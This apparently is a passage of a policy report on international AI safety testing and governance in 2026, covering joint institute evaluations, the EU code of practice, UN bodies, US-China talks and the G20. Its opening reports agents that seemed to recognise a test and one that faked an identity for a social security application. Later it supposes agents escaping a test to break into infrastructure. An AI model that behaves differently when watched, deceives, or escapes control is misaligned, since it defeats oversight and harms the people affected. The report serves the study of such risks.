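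AI judges could not reliably replace human reviewers. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with them on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%, and both judges were usually too lenient. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the judges classified the request as innocent. This is a serious problem for rapid testing because human reviewers cannot check every action of every new model.

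Some agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass it and still be dangerous in use.

### Broken tests and lucky attempts

The other part of the third exercise was about hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 security puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text the models could process produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random made one model perform worse, although the detailed results and the summary differ on which one.

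The institutes still have to worry about method. The choice of puzzles had a large effect on the scores even though they had first agreed on a common set-up, which they had not done in 2024.

Results also depended on luck. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model had mixed results on 57% of them, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model had mixed results on 49%. Two careful testers who each made one attempt could therefore easily disagree about what a model can do. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so reliable testing can be done with a limited number.

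Some of the tests were also faulty. On the easier set, Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. An official who saw only the final score would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

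The United States does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise, though the third used hacking tests that CAISI had adapted. None of the exercises was meant to decide whether a company should release a model. Individual institutes do test unreleased models, but under their own agreements with companies.

### The first shared guide

Network members published a list of agreed practices and open questions in early 2026, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from Britain's AI Security Institute. They completed their first full guide that July, 20 months after the San Francisco meeting.

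NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers guidance for outside evaluators, drawing on the kinds of mistakes the joint tests exposed. It recommends that evaluators decide what to measure before they start, and check that a public test is neither too easy nor already in the model's training data. They should adjust their instructions until the model performs at the level they want to measure, and record each change. They should also compare an AI judge's grades with human grades on a sample of answers.

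The guide's advice is good, but it covers only automated tests that already exist. The two main dangers in the Seoul ministers' statement need other methods. Testing whether a model helps people with weapons requires an "uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Testing whether a model evades human oversight requires a "propensity evaluation", which measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The guide leaves out both methods, along with agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results.

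NAAIMES started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run these first, and it refers readers to other organisations' guidance on agents and uplift studies. That order is reasonable, but two years after Seoul the network still had no guide of its own on either of the dangers that ministers had singled out. It will cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The common evaluation framework promised in the Paris Call will also need agreement on the remaining topics.

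Members have also published their own advice on some open questions. Canada's institute favours sharing nearly everything about a test except details that would help an attacker or let developers train models for that test. France's institute recommends starting with tests that need few resources and testing more thoroughly only where those find something.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU set rules for frontier models more quickly through its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts began drafting the code in September 2024, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. This took about ten months, roughly a quarter as long as EN 18286 took.

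The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also write a safety framework, define risk levels in advance, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must report serious incidents too, within two days for the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure.

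NAAIMES notes in its guide that an appendix to the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to measure what they are meant to measure. A company that scored its model with the faulty hacking puzzle would struggle to meet this requirement. However, the code does not prescribe specific tests or a maximum score, so two companies can set different limits for the same danger.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only this chapter. The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, so Meta, which refused to sign, has to show by other means that it complies.

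The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion, far more than a single violation could cost under California's SB 53. The EU code therefore has much more force than the Seoul commitments, although its force depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge a company's own evaluation.

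The code is also temporary in principle. Companies can rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard would give them a presumption of conformity.

### Guidance from industry and the United States

The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes guidance on testing. This guidance can appear quickly because a few companies with similar problems write it. For instance, the Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the network's second joint test and covers multilingual testing for weapons and hacking risks. It acknowledges that researchers still know little about how cultural blind spots affect these risks.

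Government tests can therefore influence companies without a formal standard. But the Forum's members choose which practices to recommend and whether to follow them, and the public has no vote or right of appeal.

The American centre also writes voluntary guidance. It opened a draft on automated testing of language models and agents, NIST AI 800-2, to public comment until 31 March 2026, and the network's guide draws heavily on that draft. NIST said at the time that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". In February 2026, the centre started an initiative on standards for AI agents, covering their security, how they identify themselves and how they work with other systems.

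Questions such as how an AI agent proves who sent it are easier to standardise than tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies want their agents to work with one another's software, so they have a commercial reason to agree on the answers. They have much less reason to agree on a test that might delay their next model.

### Faster ways to write a standard

NIST has tried to shorten drafting, the slowest part of the process, through its "zero drafts" project. NIST staff collect comments from anyone interested, write a first text, and offer it to a standards body as a starting point. The committee still has to discuss and vote on the draft, but experts who cannot attend years of meetings can influence it early.

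ISO and IEC committees can also publish a technical specification, which is easier to approve than a full standard. SC 42 has started one on red-teaming AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7. Such a document can explain how to plan and record an attack on a model, but it would not by itself give governments a limit on how many successful attacks are acceptable.

The European standards for high-risk systems do not include a test of whether a frontier model can help make a weapon. The code of practice fills some of this gap, and may have to for years if a standard for these models takes as long as EN 18286 did.

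### Set a minimum now, or wait?

People who want standards soon argue that waiting leaves each company to decide what counts as a proper test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that current outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are normal in other industries. They propose audits at four levels of assurance, so that a government could demand basic checks now and stricter ones as methods improve. Some of them work for organisations that audit, test or insure AI, and would benefit from more demand for audits. But accountants also benefit from demand for financial audits, and few people think those should be abolished for that reason.

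Others fear that committees will lock in weak tests. The Frontier Model Forum treats formal standards as a longer-term project, to be developed in parallel with better science, tools and practices. Its members would have to meet those standards, so they have an interest in delay, but their concern is serious. If a committee had adopted the mathematics test from the first joint exercise, every leading developer would now pass it and buyers would learn nothing from the result. A weak safety test would be worse, because a company could cite a pass as evidence that a dangerous model was safe.

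The two sides disagree less if one separates how to run a test from which test to use. The joint exercises already support some minimum rules for running tests: make several attempts at each task, check that every task can be solved, compare AI judges with human ones, and publish the settings and the margin of error. These rules would have applied equally well to the models of 2024 and 2026, and a standards body could adopt them without deciding which capabilities are dangerous. The hacking puzzles and pass marks could go in a separate document that specialists revise every few months.

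Companies might do only what such a minimum required and present that as enough. A regulator could reduce this risk by treating the minimum as a condition for taking a company's results seriously, not as proof that its model is safe. Even with better measurement, the regulator would still have to decide how much danger to accept.

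## Do the summits and the G7 still set the international agenda?

The summits and the G7 shape the international agenda less than they did in 2023. By the end of 2026, the American and Chinese presidents were discussing AI incidents directly with each other, and the United Nations had its own scientific panel and global meeting on AI. Britain, which started the summit series, was planning to seek its next safety agreement at the G20 instead. But most of this newer work is still only planned, so no other forum has clearly taken over.

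### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes the experts and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country. They review research on AI and publish a yearly summary, which can inform policy but must not prescribe it. They are not allowed to cover military uses.

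The UN panel's job is very close to that of the International AI Safety Report. The main difference is that all 193 UN members have a say in who sits on the panel, while Britain chose the report's chair. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026 but lost by 117 votes to 2, and the panel went ahead.

A second panel could notice problems the first overlooks, such as a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice in a language few AI researchers speak. But the second panel also takes up the time of some of the same experts and officials. If the two reports disagree about a risk, a minister who doesn't want to act can quote the more reassuring one.

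The other new body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member and to companies, academics and campaigners. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside AI for Good, which attracted a record number of visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion. The Dialogue cannot make rules, and its influence depends on what governments do with the summary elsewhere. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

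The Security Council has much more power, since its decisions can bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed its ambassadors on the risks of AI, according to a caption in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Council therefore heard from both Hugging Face and the developer involved in the July attack on it.

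A briefing does not oblige anyone to do anything, though. Any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a binding decision. The United States would very likely veto one on AI as long as it rejects global governance of the technology.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force. Its parties would have to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to assess risks and give people a way to complain about serious violations of their rights. Each party would report to a conference of the parties, which could make recommendations but not impose fines.

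The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still comply with international law. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption matters most for frontier AI, because a laboratory may build and test a model for months before releasing it, and the Hugging Face attack began during a test. A court might decide afterwards that such a test endangered people's rights and that the exemption did not apply, but before the attack the developer could have argued fairly convincingly that the test was exempt.

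The convention is also harder to join than a UN treaty. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel helped write it and have signed it. A country outside Europe that took no part in writing it, such as India or Kenya, can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of all existing parties.

### China's cooperation organisation

China has set out to build a permanent organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. It will be based in Shanghai and aims to promote international co-operation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". UN Secretary-General António Guterres was in Shanghai for the signing, which gave the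 project some diplomatic standing.

China's foreign ministry presents the organisation as a response to developing countries' wishes and a way to narrow the gap in access to AI. These aims are closer to those of the New Delhi summit than to Bletchley's. A permanent headquarters could help it run projects from one year to the next, which the AI summits have struggled to do because each host starts again.

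The aims China Daily describes would not oblige any member to test a model or restrain a developer. Smaller members may also find it awkward to question the safety of Chinese models in an organisation that China proposed and hosts. The G7 has the same problem, because the United States is its most powerful member and home to most of the companies concerned.

### The American-Chinese talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the September talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, but Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

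After the Washington meeting, the White House announced a regular U.S.-China dialogue on AI, to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House also announced a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Both accounts are fair, since the two leaders agreed to keep talking but did not agree on any rule for AI.

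The incident channel is the most useful idea to come out of these talks. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might reasonably suspect the American government. A quick message from Washington could explain that the break-in was an accident and help the Chinese company stop the agents. The channel would work only if American officials learned of the escape promptly and were willing to admit it, and Chinese officials believed them.

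Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that the mechanism was not yet operational. The two sides had communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials, which may be too slow for an attack that AI agents carry out overnight. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would use the talks to work out how to warn each other and share ways of testing advanced systems.

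Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two governments had agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, but that it remained unclear what the mechanism would cover and how it would work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that a key measure of success would be whether such agreements turned into working arrangements. By that measure, the November meeting added little to the September one.

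The more surprising result concerned military AI. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. The wording is also close to a principle in the A Coruña text on military AI, which neither country endorsed.

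But the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. It is unclear, for example, whether an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute is involved enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

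Trump also announced, without giving details, that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). That same week he had told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he objects mainly to rules from international bodies and not to terms he negotiates himself with Xi. If so, Washington will take direct talks with Beijing more seriously than the AI summits.

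Rivalry limits what the talks can achieve. Three days before the meeting, the Trump administration tightened its restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in September that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

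### Pax Silica

The United States has meanwhile built a group that excludes China. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, began in December 2025 when the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that these six countries and four newer members, Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration.

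The declaration concerns access to the materials and technology for AI rather than their safe use. According to VOA, the signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They also want to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that AI supply chains depend on, and to act together against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies".

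The passages of the text that the State Department highlighted do not mention China, but few readers will have doubted that they referred to it. VOA paraphrased Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, as replying that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. The State Department had said at the launch that it did not mean to isolate any one country.

The ten signatories do not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. The signatories therefore cannot control the supply chain alone. But several of them have large budgets for data centres, and for those governments access to American chips is probably a stronger reason to co-operate than any summit declaration.

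### The G20 in Miami and Manchester

The G20 is the obvious place to bring the American and Chinese tracks together with everyone else's. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together account for about 85% of world economic output and two-thirds of the world's population.

G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), so there are no results yet. Expectations for AI safety are low. The United States, which holds the presidency, has cut 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. AI is on the agenda as a field for innovation, alongside deregulation and energy. In July, people familiar with the preparations told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington was hollowing out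 the agenda.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 with nearly the opposite plan. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the heart of the presidency and seek "a single set of global principles and standards", as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reported. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact, after the city where G20 leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027.

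10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" for the compact:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Openness.** Developers share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Checking.** Independent experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

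These are still general, but the first three return to the concerns of Bletchley and Seoul after two summits that mostly avoided them. Independent checking would also fill the biggest gap in the Hiroshima reports, if governments agreed on which experts would do it and what they could see.

A letter from Britain's AI Security Institute prompted the announcement. The institute believes, with high uncertainty, that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee it, and warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, so G20 governments could start work on them much sooner.

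The main obstacle is the United States. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's plan with a September post by Trump saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. G20 leaders normally work by consensus, so American opposition could remove the difficult parts of the compact or leave Britain with a statement that the most important member has not joined. Trump's plan for guardrails with Xi gives Britain some hope, since terms the two presidents had already accepted would be easier to add to the compact.

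*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker". Beijing may doubt Britain's impartiality, because Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration two weeks before he announced the compact. AI will also have to compete for attention with debt and development finance, which are other possible British priorities according to a Reuters report relayed in myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*.

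Burnham chose the G20 even though the next AI summit, in Geneva, will take place five months earlier, partly because Britain will host the G20 and can set its agenda. But a compact of this kind would need heads of government, and Switzerland does not plan to invite them to Geneva.

### Who sits where

Every country in this table belongs to the UN. The columns show which of them have joined the other forums and texts.

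| Country | New Delhi declaration | G7 | G20 | Council of Europe convention | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Britain, Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | No |
| France, Germany, Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the EU | No |
| India, South Korea | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
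| Israel | Yes | No | No | Signed | Yes |
| Switzerland | Yes | No | No | Signed | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya, Rwanda | Yes | No | Only through the African Union | No | No |

The United States, Britain and Japan appear in every column. China appears in only two, but it also holds direct talks with Washington and has its own organisation in Shanghai. Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia belong to the G20 but to none of the smaller groups.

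Like most countries, Kenya and Rwanda have no seat of their own in any forum smaller than the AI summits. China's new organisation is aimed at governments like these. Western governments that dislike it would have a stronger case against it if they offered these countries a seat in another forum.

### The argument over venue

How quickly a group of countries reaches agreement seems to depend more on how much its members already agree than on how many there are. Supporters of small groups say that a few like-minded countries can agree quickly, and Pax Silica did go from a founding declaration to a second text with ten signatories in less than a year. But its members already wanted secure supplies of chips, so they had little to argue about. In their bilateral talks, the United States and China had still not produced a working incident channel two months after announcing it.

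Small groups also leave out people who bear the consequences. If American agents broke into a hospital network in Nairobi, the proposed channel would give Kenya no warning, even though Kenyan patients would be at risk. The G7 and Pax Silica do exclude China, which is the usual complaint about small groups, but including China does not solve this problem.

Universal bodies, by contrast, have a reputation for being legitimate but weak. The UN panel mostly fits it, since its members may not recommend policies or discuss military AI. Even with these limits, the United States did not support the panel. The Council of Europe's convention suggests that large membership is not the only cause of weak texts, since far fewer countries negotiated it and it still exempts defence, most national security work and most research.

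The General Assembly has an advantage over the G20 and the AI summits because it can decide by majority vote. The United States could oppose the scientific panel but could not stop it or weaken it at the last minute. A majority vote is enough to set up a panel that needs only experts and a small budget, but it would not be enough for inspecting frontier models, because most of their developers are American and an inspector would need the US government's co-operation.

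Others see the number of forums as a strength, because governments can try an idea in one place and copy it elsewhere if it works. Incident reporting is the best example. The EU already requires it from the largest developers, the United States and China are discussing it, the signatories of the Paris Call are studying an international mechanism, and Britain wants it in the Manchester Compact. If the American-Chinese version fails because of mistrust, the others can continue.

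The drawback of having so many forums is that powerful governments and companies can choose the one that imposes the fewest obligations on them. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership, stayed out of the A Coruña text and the Paris Call, and put its effort into Pax Silica and talks with Xi, where it has most control over the terms. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic could brief the Security Council without accepting any duty to it. Small countries lack this freedom, because a ministry with three officials working on AI cannot follow half a dozen processes.

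Overlap between the forums does less harm if they use the same definitions. If the US and China decide that only threats to national security count as serious, a developer might have to report a long failure at a water company to the EU under its code, while the US government would not have to tell China about it. A shared definition of a serious AI incident would be a realistic first item for the British standards, and G20 governments could agree on it without settling who should govern AI.
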